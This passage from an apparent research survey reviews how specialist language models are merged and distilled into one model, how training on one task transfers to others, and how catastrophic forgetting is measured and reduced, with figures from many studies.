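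General reasoning still lagged, so Liang and colleagues averaged the student's weights with those of the general-reasoning specialist and trained it for ten more updates. This moved the student closer to that specialist but further from the domain-reasoning specialist. Without the domain-reasoning specialist brought back as a teacher, the student's score in that domain dropped to 96.6 per cent of the specialist's. With both specialists as teachers, no domain ended below 98.9 per cent, and overall recovery reached 97.0 per cent. In a second test, with five specialists made from an open 4-billion-weight model, recovery was 97.5 per cent.

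Chang and colleagues needed much less. They started from their equal merge and drew the same number of questions from each domain. After 50 updates the average had risen from 67.6 to 69.8, and the student had closed 92 per cent of the gap to the best specialists. More elaborate schedules gave no better results. A merge with hand-tuned values of *λ* started 0.9 points higher but finished level. Starting from a merge rather than the common model mattered far more, since the student needed 200 updates from the common model to reach the score that the merge had before any training.

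With three specialists, in mathematics, code and instruction following, Yao (2026), in *DRD-MOPD*, found little left for distillation to do. The common model averaged 25.94 and the specialists 31.64 in their own domains, but the plain sum of the three task vectors scored 32.44. Distillation raised this only to 32.83. (The initials stand for domain-routed delta optimisation, a way of training each specialist's changes separately within the combined model.)

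| Study | Specialists | Recovery by merging | Recovery after on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 8-billion-weight model | 3 | 99% | 98–99% |
| Yao | 3 | 114% | 121% |
| Chang and colleagues | 5 | 74% | 92% |
| Liang and colleagues, 35-billion-weight model | 6 | 24–42% | 97% |

These percentages exaggerate differences when specialisation itself gained little. Liang and colleagues' common model averaged 70.10 and their specialists 73.67, so the best merge, at 42 per cent, and the final student, at 97 per cent, are only two points apart on the benchmarks.

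There is no such figure for the two largest collections. The evaluations of Solar Open 2 (twelve specialists) and Motif 3 (seven) compare the finished model with other companies' models and give no scores for the specialists themselves. Both models do well in those comparisons. Solar Open 2 also scored 70.4 per cent on a standard set of software repairs, against 15.4 for its predecessor. But it had a new architecture and new training data as well, and we cannot tell from the scores how much of the specialists' ability was lost in consolidation.

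### Is the student's own writing worth the cost?

On-policy distillation takes a lot of processor time because the student writes fresh answers throughout training. Xie and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on answers that the specialists had written in advance. With the 8-billion-weight model, both methods recovered between 97.9 and 99.3 per cent of the gain. Distillation used 383 processor-hours on one set of specialists and 416 on the other, while fine-tuning used 26 and 18. These figures exclude the one-off processor time needed to write the specialists' answers.

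Xie and colleagues then repeated four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy distillation over fine-tuning. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and, for fine-tuning, kept only the teacher's correct answers. The on-policy advantage shrank in every case. In the one study that also combined several specialists from a common checkpoint, the fine-tuning score rose from 23.8 to 32.1, compared with 32.6 for on-policy distillation.

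Liang and colleagues found the opposite. Fine-tuning on their specialists' correct answers recovered only 10.7 per cent of the gain. Chang and colleagues also found that training on answers written by the student worked better, by 1.2 points. But both groups used the same learning rate for the two methods, and Xie and colleagues found that training on teachers' answers worked best at a rate about five times as high. A poorly chosen learning rate may therefore explain part of the gap. Drift may explain another part, because Liang and colleagues' specialists had moved much further from the common model than those in Xie and colleagues' main tests. Nobody has yet tried fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate on specialists that had drifted so far.

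There is some evidence that on-policy distillation protects a student's other abilities better than fine-tuning does. Xie and colleagues used 8-billion-weight specialists to teach a 1.7-billion-weight student. On the three agent tasks, fine-tuning recovered 99 per cent of the specialists' gain, compared with 73 per cent for on-policy distillation. But fine-tuning lowered scores in unrelated domains by 14.8 points, while on-policy distillation lowered them by 3.3.

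### Training on every domain at once

Specialising and then consolidating is only worthwhile if it beats simpler routes on quality, cost or convenience. It has no clear lead on quality. Xie and colleagues also trained single models with reinforcement learning on all three domains together. These models recovered between 92 and 104 per cent of the separate specialists' gains, averaging about 99 per cent over eight combinations of model and domains. On-policy distillation averaged about 97 per cent. Morrison and colleagues found a similarly small gap between combined experts and a retrained model.

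Chang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on data from all five domains, and it scored below the specialist in each domain. This comparison is weaker because the specialists had also been trained with reinforcement learning and the joint model had not.

Separate training is therefore useful mainly because developers can change one domain's methods without retuning a joint run. Joint training also has to reconcile conflicting updates to the same weights, and training specialists separately only postpones that conflict until consolidation. Each time a specialist improves, developers also have to consolidate again, keeping the old specialists as teachers. For Liang and colleagues, one consolidation took 550 processor-hours and the final repair took another 35.

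A developer could also train one model on the domains in sequence. The main comparisons in these papers leave that option out, but one of Chang and colleagues' specialists comes close to it. Their document specialist started as the model fine-tuned on all five domains and then received reinforcement learning on documents and charts. It averaged 68.4 across the five domains, above the 67.6 for the merge of all five specialists and 1.4 points below the distilled student. Broad training followed by one well-chosen specialism was therefore competitive with merging.

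### Students that beat their teachers

A student that only matches its twelve teachers does no more than twelve specialists behind a perfect router, so it isn't evidence that the specialists improved one another. Upstage says it wanted to match the specialists and not to "out-train them". Rewarding the student for right answers as well as for agreeing with its teachers might have let it overtake them, but Upstage chose not to, partly because rewards can be gamed. Motif Technologies also left out rewards for right answers.

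If what one specialist learned helps in another's domain, the student should sometimes outscore a teacher in that teacher's own domain. This has happened in a few cases, and Chang and colleagues report the best-explained one. Their student scored 57.1 on embodied understanding, the judgement of space and position that a robot needs, compared with 56.0 for the specialist in that domain. The embodied specialist was best at two of the domain's four tests, but the specialist in general questions about images was better at a third, and the document specialist at the fourth. The merged model kept some of each one's strength, and distillation then improved it most on a test where the embodied specialist still had a large lead. With the four narrower specialists, the student lost its advantage, scoring 55.0 after 50 updates.

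So the student did better mainly because it combined skills that different specialists already had. A router that chose the best specialist for each test, instead of one for the whole domain, would have averaged about 57.8 and beaten the student. Consolidation was still useful, because nobody had to know in advance which specialist was good at what.

Liang and colleagues' student beat the perception specialist, 62.90 to 61.63, which the paper does not explain. The TIES merge scored poorly overall but beat the specialist in business understanding, 83.06 to 81.33. Combining models can evidently improve on a specialist even when it damages other skills.

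Yao's student scored above the original specialist in all three domains. In mathematics and code, however, its teacher was the merged model, and it scored slightly below that teacher in both. It learned from the specialist only in instruction following, where it scored 49.25 to the specialist's 47.04. Yao ran each benchmark once, so small differences may be chance.

Xie and colleagues' jointly trained 8-billion-weight model scored 45.3 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while the best separate specialist scored 41.2. Training on instruction following and database queries alongside mathematics may have helped. This is only a hint, however, because the competition has just 30 problems and the distilled students stayed at the specialist's level.

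The clearest transfer in these studies appeared in the specialists before they were combined. Chang and colleagues tested every specialist in every domain. Training on science and mathematics alone raised the common model's score on documents and charts from 71.8 to 77.5, close to the 78.3 of a specialist trained only on documents. The same training cut its score for locating items on a computer screen from 51.3 to 15.9. The document specialist's score in science and mathematics rose from 64.7 to 71.5 during its final stage of reinforcement learning on documents. Both domains require multi-step reasoning about pictures, which may be the skill that carried over.

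Yao's design offers a way to send such gains back to the specialists. It keeps each specialist's changes as a separate component throughout the joint training. The student answers with all the components added together, but training on answers in one domain adjusts only that domain's component. Afterwards, a developer can add a single component to the common model to recover a specialist. The extracted specialists scored 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than the originals across the three domains. However, they had also received 20 more training updates, so being part of the combined model may not be the cause.

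Testing the stronger claim, that a common base makes each new specialist easier to train, would require a second round of training. A developer would train the same new specialist from both the original common model and the consolidated one, then compare how many examples each run needed. These studies report results only up to the first consolidation.

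## When training on one task helps or harms another

To measure transfer from task A to task B, a researcher trains one model on both tasks and another on B alone, then compares their scores on B:

transfer (A → B) = score on B after training on A and B − score on B after training on B alone

A transfer score means little unless it states whether data or compute was held equal. Suppose a model trained on 1,000 medical cases scores 70 on a medical test, and a model trained on the same cases plus 1,000 contracts scores 72. At equal medical data, the transfer from law is +2. But the second model also trained for twice as long. If the developer had used the extra time to train on another 1,000 medical cases instead, and the model had scored 75, the transfer at equal compute would be −3. The +2 matters to a hospital that has no more cases, and the −3 to a developer who can buy more.

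In real experiments too, the training budget can determine whether joint training beats separate training. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and the use of software tools. One model trained on all five domains together for 1,000 steps and averaged 61.2 on nine benchmarks. Five specialists trained for 200 steps each, using the same total compute, and averaged 57.0 once combined. With twice the compute, at 400 steps each, the best way of combining them gave 61.6, slightly above joint training.

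### Reading a transfer table

A transfer table has a row for each training task and a column for each test task. Filling it in according to the definition takes one training run for each task and one for each pair of tasks, which is 21 runs for six tasks and 5,050 for a hundred. As a shortcut, most studies train on task A alone and compare the model's scores on task B before and after.

*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train four separate copies of another 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3, each in a different domain. The table below shows the points gained or lost.

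| Trained on | Mathematics | Coding | Question answering | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +23.7 | +5.1 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| Coding | +16.4 | +23.1 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Question answering | +12.1 | +2.5 | +2.7 | −0.7 |
| Creative writing | −3.4 | −1.4 | −0.1 | +3.8 |

Training on coding improved mathematics three times as much as training on mathematics improved coding. There is no reason to expect the two effects to be equal, because one task may train most of the skills another needs, along with many others. The model may also start much closer to competence in one of them. Each row comes from a single run, so the smallest entries could be noise.

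Testing a model on a second task without training it on that task can show a benefit from the first, even when training on both gives a worse result than training on the second alone. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 base model on puzzles alone, and its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 40.2 to 58.4. But in their final evaluation, a model trained on puzzles and then on mathematics scored 79.7, slightly below the 82.8 for mathematics alone.

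Tool use shows the reverse. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training on any one of the other four domains changed the tool-use score by less than a point. Yet the model trained jointly on all five domains, with only 12 per cent of its data from tool use, scored 60.7, against 59.1 for the tool-use specialist. The paper's explanation is that the other domains contain no tool calls, so they cannot teach tool use alone but can support it once the model sees some examples.

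Gains from very low starting scores can be misleading. The base model in Yang, Wang and colleagues' study scored about 10 per cent on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Training on mathematics raised the score by nine points, to 19.6 per cent, still below chance. Much of that gain probably came from the model learning to format its answers so that the marking software accepted them. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports the same problem. Its base model scored 13 per cent on a mathematics test, largely because it did not follow the required answer format. Fine-tuning on worked examples raised the score to 55 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65. The ten-point gain from reinforcement learning is much better evidence of transfer than the 42-point gain from fine-tuning.

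### When gradients conflict

Goldfeder and colleagues attribute negative transfer partly to tasks that "impose conflicting gradients". A task's loss is the error that training tries to reduce, and its gradient is the direction of weight change that would raise that loss fastest, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Plain joint training on two tasks adds their gradients and moves the weights against the sum.

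Suppose a model has two weights and is trained on two tasks, whose gradients are *g*₁ = (1, 0) and *g*₂ = (−2, 1). Their sum is *d* = (−1, 1). Changing the weights by −*ηd*, where *η* is small, changes each task's loss by about −*η*(*g* · *d*). Since *g*₁ · *d* = −1 and *g*₂ · *d* = 3, the first task's loss rises by about *η* and the second's falls by about 3*η*. The total loss falls by about 2*η*, so a developer who watches only the total would not notice that the first task is getting worse.

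Yu, Kumar and colleagues proposed a correction called PCGrad in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020). When two gradients point in opposing directions, meaning that *g*₁ · *g*₂ is negative, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. The first gradient becomes

*g*₁ − (*g*₁ · *g*₂ / |*g*₂|²) *g*₂

and the second changes in the same way with the roles swapped. Here *g*₁ · *g*₂ = −2, so the corrected gradients are (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1), and their sum is (0.2, 1.4). A step against this sum lowers the first loss by 0.2*η* and the second by *η*.

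PCGrad's corrected step is exactly as long as the original step, but it lowers the total loss by 1.2*η* instead of 2*η*. It also equals 3*g*₁ + 1.4*g*₂, so a developer could have taken the same step without PCGrad by giving the first task about twice the weight of the second.

That equivalence helps explain an objection two groups raised in 2022. Kurin and colleagues, in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that simply adding up the losses did as well as PCGrad and similar methods when it also used standard techniques for stabilizing training. Xin and colleagues, in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, found that such methods balanced tasks no better than a weighted sum of the losses with well-chosen weights.

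Newer evidence from language models is limited but agrees with the earlier findings. Ding and colleagues compared plain joint training with a method called CGPO, which computes each domain's update separately before changing the weights. Joint training averaged 65.6 and CGPO averaged 65.3, in one run each.

Ding and colleagues also found that the gradient of the whole model is a poor guide to interference between tasks. The gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed almost at right angles throughout joint training, which suggests that neither task should affect the other. But when a model learned mathematics and then question answering, its mathematics score fell by 6.6 points.

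This is partly because a gradient describes only a very small step. At the best possible weights for mathematics, the mathematics gradient is zero, so no other task's gradient can conflict with it. Moving the weights a distance *s* from that point still raises the mathematics loss by about ½*κs*², where *κ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in that direction. If *κ* is large, even a small move can raise it a lot.

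Averaging over the whole model also hides local conflict. Among the neurons that training had changed most in both domains, the two sets of changes tended to oppose each other in layers 3 to 6 and agree in layers 14 to 21. Ding and colleagues then undid the changes from question-answering training in 1.3 per cent of the neurons, chosen for signs of conflict, and recovered 20 per cent of the lost mathematics accuracy. Undoing the changes in the same number of randomly chosen neurons recovered none. Undoing a larger selection of changes, including some to attention weights, recovered 57 per cent and hardly affected question answering.

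### Reasoning: shared skills or a better use of old ones

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest early test on language models in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers, and drew 3,000 from each of six domains. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion weights on each domain separately and on all six together.

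Performance on mathematics, coding and science improved readily after training on other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (working out what a program would output) improved mainly with training on their own data. The model trained on all six domains generally matched or beat the single-domain models, but it had the same amount of data per domain and therefore six times as much in total.

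Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. It had already exposed the base models to a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out their ability in these subjects. If so, a large gain in mathematics after training on logic is stronger evidence about the base model than about what logic and mathematics share.

Other results support this reading. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on ordinary chat prompts, with a separate model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as training on mathematics itself. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used several methods to combine five domains in one model. The combined models solved more competition mathematics problems than the starting model on the first attempt, but not when every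 model had 32 attempts. Training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. Logic may be different, since Cheng and colleagues' models, trained on the whole of Guru, solved grid puzzles that the starting models missed even after many attempts. Puzzles of this type are rare in pretraining data.

The studies disagree about particular pairs of tasks. Wu and colleagues found that mathematics training raised the GPQA science score by about five points, nearly as much as science training did. Their clearest case of harm came from training on instruction following (obeying explicit constraints such as a word limit), which lowered a 4-billion-weight model's tool-use score by 9.8 points. *To Mix or To Merge* reports a half-point rise on the same tool-use test, using what appears to be the same instruction-following data on a different 4-billion-weight version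 of Qwen3. Wu and colleagues' model had started at 63.9 and the other at 50.1, so it had more skill to lose. Mathematics training helped coding in Ding and colleagues' experiment, but *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which mathematics training lowered coding scores by 3.2 points and raised puzzle scores by 13.4. The results in a transfer table evidently depend on the starting model and training recipe as well as the tasks.

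The order of training also matters. In Yang, Wang and colleagues' experiments, learning mathematics first raised the final science score by 2.5 points, while learning science first lowered the final mathematics score by 5.0. Learning science before logic lowered the logic score by 7.6 points. But when the model learned logic, science and mathematics together, it scored 95.4 on logic, compared with 88.1 for a logic specialist. The size of that gain is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives 97.7 for logic training alone. So logic and science are not simply incompatible, though a developer who tested only one order might conclude that they were.

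Training on the same problems can help or harm performance on other tasks, depending on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model on mathematics only. One copy learned by reinforcement learning from its own attempts, and another by imitating correct solutions from a larger model.

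| Average score | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning, such as conversation | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

The model learned nearly as much mathematics from imitation but became much worse at the everyday tasks. Imitation also changed the model's internal features and output probabilities much more. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern among the more than 20 published models they tested.

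The paper's transfer index divides the average percentage gain on other tasks by the average percentage gain in mathematics. The index should be read alongside the raw scores because, for the reinforcement-learning model, 87 per cent of the total percentage gain in other reasoning comes from one planning test on which the base model had scored only 10.7.

Training on harder problems can also limit the benefit to fewer tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on mostly difficult mathematics problems instead of the full range, its score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its score on HumanEval, a test of fairly simple programming, fell from 82.3 to 73.1. Its score on a harder programming test barely changed.

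### Games and robots

Games allow a stricter test, in which a model trains on several games and then plays one it has never seen. Google DeepMind's SIMA (2024) followed written instructions in commercial video games and research environments, using only the picture on the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. It did 67 per cent better on average than agents that each trained in a single environment. Versions of SIMA trained with one game left out did nearly as well in that game, on average, as a specialist trained on it.

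This is stronger evidence of shared skill than most of the reasoning results, because the comparison is with a specialist rather than an untrained model. Many games share conventions, though, such as using the same keys to walk and a menu to build things.

SIMA 2 (2025), which is built on Google's Gemini model, outperformed the first SIMA in two games left out of its training: ASKA, a Viking survival game, and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. This improvement is hard to attribute to transfer between games, because Gemini had presumably already been trained on a lot of text about games. Separating the two effects would require comparing Gemini models trained with and without SIMA 2's training games.

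Transfer between robots has to work across different bodies. Open X-Embodiment (2023) pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, its smaller model, RT-1-X (about 35 million weights), succeeded about 50 per cent more often than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots.

Pooling harmed performance where data was plentiful. On a set of skills for Google's robot, a model trained only on that robot's data succeeded 92 per cent of the time, while RT-1-X, trained on the pooled data, succeeded 73 per cent of the time. The much larger RT-2-X, with 55 billion weights, was also trained on the pooled data and reached 91 per cent. Its size probably helped, but its training on images and text from the web may have helped too.

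The best evidence for transfer between robot bodies comes from testing Google's robot on skills that appeared in another robot's recordings but not in its own. RT-2-X, which was trained on data pooled from several robots, succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.3 per cent for a model of the same size trained without the pooled data. When the researchers removed only the other robot's recordings, success fell to 42.8 per cent, so most of the gain came from those recordings.

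Google DeepMind reports similar behaviour in Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025), which was trained on data from a pair of table-mounted arms, another two-armed robot and a humanoid. The humanoid could perform some tasks that appeared only in the data from the table-mounted arms.

### Languages

The largest table of transfer results is for languages. In *ATLAS* (2025), Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights, and estimated transfer between about 1,400 pairs of languages. Languages with a common script or family tended to help each other most, as Swedish helped Norwegian and Indonesian helped Malay. English was among the most widely useful sources, probably in part because English text is so plentiful and varied. Here too, one language could help another more than it was helped in return.

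Adding languages also uses up capacity. According to *ATLAS*, doubling the number of languages without loss in any of them takes about 1.18 times as many weights and 1.66 times as much text. Since twice as many languages share that text, each needs about 17 per cent less than before. The theory of shared representations also predicts a saving in data per task, but the saving in its idealised examples is far larger.

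### Where larger models help

In all these fields, the most useful sources supply something the target's own data lacks. A laboratory with a few hundred robot recordings gains from a million others, and Malay gains from the larger supply of Indonesian text. A target with plenty of data has less to gain and can lose capacity to the other tasks, as Google's robot did. Tasks may also harm each other when they differ in what counts as a good answer. Training on creative writing lowered mathematics and coding scores in Ding and colleagues' table, and creative writing also used the most distinct set of neurons.

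The robot and language results both suggest that more capacity reduces the first kind of harm, although the robot comparison is not clean. There is much less evidence that size changes which reasoning tasks help each other. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern at 7 and 32 billion weights, and logic still needed its own data in the larger model. In Wu and colleagues' study, joint training scored 9.2 points below the specialist on a hard instruction-following test with the 4-billion-weight model, and 4.9 points below with the 8-billion-weight model. This difference cannot be attributed to size, because the smaller model was also newer and generally stronger, and instruction following made up only 19 per cent of the joint data.

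### Predicting transfer before paying for it

A developer with a hundred possible specialists cannot test every pair, so a way to predict transfer that takes little compute would be valuable. The simplest method uses what people already know about the tasks. A shared script or language family predicts transfer between languages reasonably well, but subject labels are less reliable for reasoning tasks. For example, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen3 model on 1,000 problems from one domain at a time. Training on questions about tables raised its score on program simulation by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0.

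Comparing task vectors, the changes that training makes to the weights, gives a more exact measure of similarity. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. In one middle layer, Wu and colleagues found cosines of 0.022 and 0.051 between mathematics and science in their two models. For every pair that involved instruction following or tool use, the cosine was within 0.0023 of zero. The pairs with higher cosines did help each other. But training on instruction following harmed tool use more than it harmed any other task, even though the cosine between the two was close to zero. The cosine was therefore more useful for predicting help than harm. It also saves little work, because developers have to train both specialists before they can compare them.

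Gradients are available earlier, and tasks whose gradients point in similar directions should help each other. Yang, Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of six domains during training and used the results to decide which domains to sample more often. Their model averaged 33.9 over the six domains, compared with 31.8 for random sampling and 32.1 for a method based only on how fast the model was learning each domain. The extra calculation added less than 1 per cent to the training time.

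The ranking of sources broadly matched their measured transfer, with tables near the top and mathematics at the bottom, but it predicted the amounts less well. Gradients for mathematics and coding agreed weakly with those of other domains, and sometimes opposed them, so the method sampled both less often. Scores on three of the four mathematics and coding tests still rose slightly, which the gradients did not predict. The method also works only once training is under way, and Ding and colleagues' results show that damage can appear later even when gradients are nearly perpendicular.

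Small trial runs measure transfer directly, and a shortcut table for six domains takes only six runs. But the result can change with the length of training. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, instruction following harmed tool use more as training went on, so a short trial would have underestimated the harm. A trial on a smaller or older model could also mislead, given how differently two versions of Qwen3 responded to the same data.

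If the specialists already exist, merging two of them as a trial takes minutes. In *To Mix or To Merge*, merging the coding and mathematics specialists raised the mathematics specialist's score on a mathematics test from 77.7 to 80.3, but lowered the coding specialist's score on a coding test from 65.0 to 60.4. Joint training on all five domains also beat the mathematics specialist and fell short of the coding specialist on those tests. On a hard instruction-following test, however, every pairwise merge lowered the specialist's score by 0.7 points, while joint training raised it by 1.7.

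None of these reasoning studies forecast whether one task would help or harm the other in new pairs of tasks and then counted how often the forecasts were right. For now, gradients and task vectors can help a developer choose which combinations to try. To decide whether to train a medical specialist alongside a legal one, the developer still needs to run a trial on the actual common model, long enough to show whether an early gain lasts.

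## How shared competence decays: forgetting and replacing the base

A common model can lose what its specialists have added to it. If a developer trains it on prescriptions and then on insurance claims, the second round may damage what the model learned in the first. The developer may also replace the model with a newer one that the old adapters and task vectors don't fit.

### Why new training damages old skills

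Suppose one weight affects both how the model reads a dose and how it finds the amount due on a claim, and that raising it improves the model's predictions on claims but makes it worse at reading doses. In summer, the model trains only on insurance claims, so training raises the weight. In joint training, the next batch would also include prescriptions, and training on them would lower the weight again. Without them, the error measured on claims keeps falling while the model loses its skill at reading doses. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

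The damage can stay hidden for a long time. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training a software-engineering agent by reinforcement learning, found that between steps 350 and 500 the agent lost about ten points of reward on tasks that had dropped out of its training. The usual training statistic covered only the tasks still in use, so it could not show the loss. Part of the loss came from attempts that ended early or in an invalid format, which on one set of tasks rose from 3 in 1,200 to 28. Each of these scores −1, so they could account for about four of the ten points.

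What a model forgets depends heavily on the order of training. Laskar and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on four customer-support tasks in turn, updating all its weights. Accuracy on the first task, identifying what a customer wanted, fell from 99.5 per cent to 25.9 per cent. When they reversed the order, accuracy on that task was 98.9 per cent at the end, but the score for chatbot replies, now the first task, fell from 42.3 to 27.4.

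Separate adapters on a frozen common model avoid this, so forgetting is mainly a problem when lessons are supposed to accumulate in shared weights.

### Protecting the important weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed an early remedy called elastic weight consolidation. A large network can usually do a task equally well with many different settings of its weights, so there is probably a good solution to the new task close to the old one. To find it, training minimises

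loss on the new task + Σ (*λ*/2) · *F*ᵢ · (*θ*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)²

where *θ*ᵢ is a weight and *a*ᵢ is its value after the old task. *F*ᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the model's output on the old task depends on that weight. The constant *λ* sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The penalty works like a spring on each weight, with stiffer springs on the weights that the old task needs most.

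Suppose two weights are both 0 after the old task, with importances of 9 and 0.1, and the new task's loss is ½(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂ − 2)², which is lowest when the weights add up to 2. Ordinary training moves both weights equally, to (1, 1), which raises the loss on the old task by about ½(9 + 0.1) = 4.55. With the penalty and *λ* = 1, training settles at (0.02, 1.8). The sum is 1.82, close to 2, and the old task's loss rises by only 0.16.

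Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on sets of ten Atari games that an agent learned one after another, returning to some of them later. Each game added at most one point to the agent's total score, with one point representing human-level play. With ordinary training the total stayed below one, but with the method the agent learned to play several games. In a simpler test with handwritten digits, pulling every weight equally strongly towards its old value preserved more of the old task than ordinary training did, but left the network too little freedom to learn the new one.

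### Replay and small adapters

Replay mixes some old data into the new training data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered it impractical when there are many tasks, because the stored data would grow with each one. Later measurements suggest that a little old data can be enough, at least to preserve general knowledge.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 fine-tuning experiments with models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights in twelve domains. They measured forgetting as the rise in a model's loss on the kind of general text it had originally learned from, and fitted it with

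*A* · *D*ᵝ / [(1 + *Bp*) · *N*]ᵅ + *E*

Here *D* is the number of fine-tuning tokens, *N* is the number of weights, and *p* is the fraction of original data in the mixture. The other letters are constants for each domain. Forgetting grows with the amount of new text and shrinks with the size of the model.

In this formula, adding original data has the same effect as enlarging the model by a factor of 1 + *Bp*. For biomedical papers *B* is 474, so 1 per cent of original data protects the model as much as having 5.7 times as many weights. That cuts the first term by about 70 per cent. For legal texts the factor is 3.6. Adding original data hardly affected how well the models learned the new domain.

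One per cent is a useful rule of thumb, but the constant *E* remains whatever the mixture. A particular skill, such as reading doses, can also decay with little change in the average loss on general text if few of the texts require it.

Developers who build on someone else's model often don't have its original training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that text the model generates itself can replace that data effectively, even after the model has been trained to follow instructions. The method needs spare capacity in the network. Most experiments used models of up to 46 million weights and a single new task.

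Small adapters also reduce forgetting. When Laskar and colleagues repeated their sequence with LoRA, accuracy on the first task fell to 78.6 per cent instead of 25.9. The model still made about one error in five on a task it had almost mastered. They recommend retraining on all the tasks together or adding a separate specialist where possible.

### Staying close to the original outputs

On-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it wrote itself, also reduces forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on supplied answers. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested its earlier abilities on six unrelated benchmarks. They used dozens of runs with different settings to compare the methods at equal skill on the new task. Reinforcement learning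 left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered them substantially as it improved performance on the new task.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's outputs less than fine-tuning does. Suppose the task is to name an even number, and the original model answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with 0.2 and "3" with 0.2. Reinforcement learning rewards both right answers, so it tends towards 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8", keeping their old proportions. If the supplied answers all happen to be "8", fine-tuning pushes the probability of "8" towards 1. Both models then answer correctly, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original is 0.22 for reinforcement learning and 1.61 for fine-tuning.

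To predict forgetting, the researchers used the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over inputs from the new task:

Σ π_original(*y*) · log [π_original(*y*) / π_new(*y*)]

In a small image-recognition network, this quantity accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 to 58 per cent for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models it accounted for 71 per cent. Fine-tuning the small network on correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to its original outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from which answers the model learns, and fine-tuning on well-chosen answers can have the same advantage.

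*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning led to less forgetting, but it found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52, and some models that diverged further did not forget more.

A longer test also weakens the claim that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-weight model that reads images and text on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They chose recent tasks that the model was unlikely to have seen. The first two columns of scores below are averages over the five tasks, and the last is an average over other benchmarks, on which the original model scored 59.5.

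| Training method | Right after learning each task | After all five tasks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on supplied answers | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with protected weights | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

Reinforcement learning caused a loss of 14 points and fine-tuning a loss of 22. This matches the ranking in *RL's Razor*, but 14 points is still a considerable loss.

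Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence has to be measured on the old tasks. A model can keep nearly the same outputs on insurance claims while its outputs on prescriptions change a lot. The divergence on the new task is a good substitute only when the two tasks are similar. Luo and colleagues also prove that the average reward on an old task can change by at most *R*√(*HK*/2), where *R* is the range of possible rewards, *H* is the maximum length of an answer in tokens and *K* is the average divergence per token on that task. With rewards from 0 to 1, answers of up to 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.001, the limit is 0.22.

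The proposed remedy resembles elastic weight consolidation but doesn't need the Fisher information. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises later changes to them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final score of only 56.2, so the choice of weights matters.

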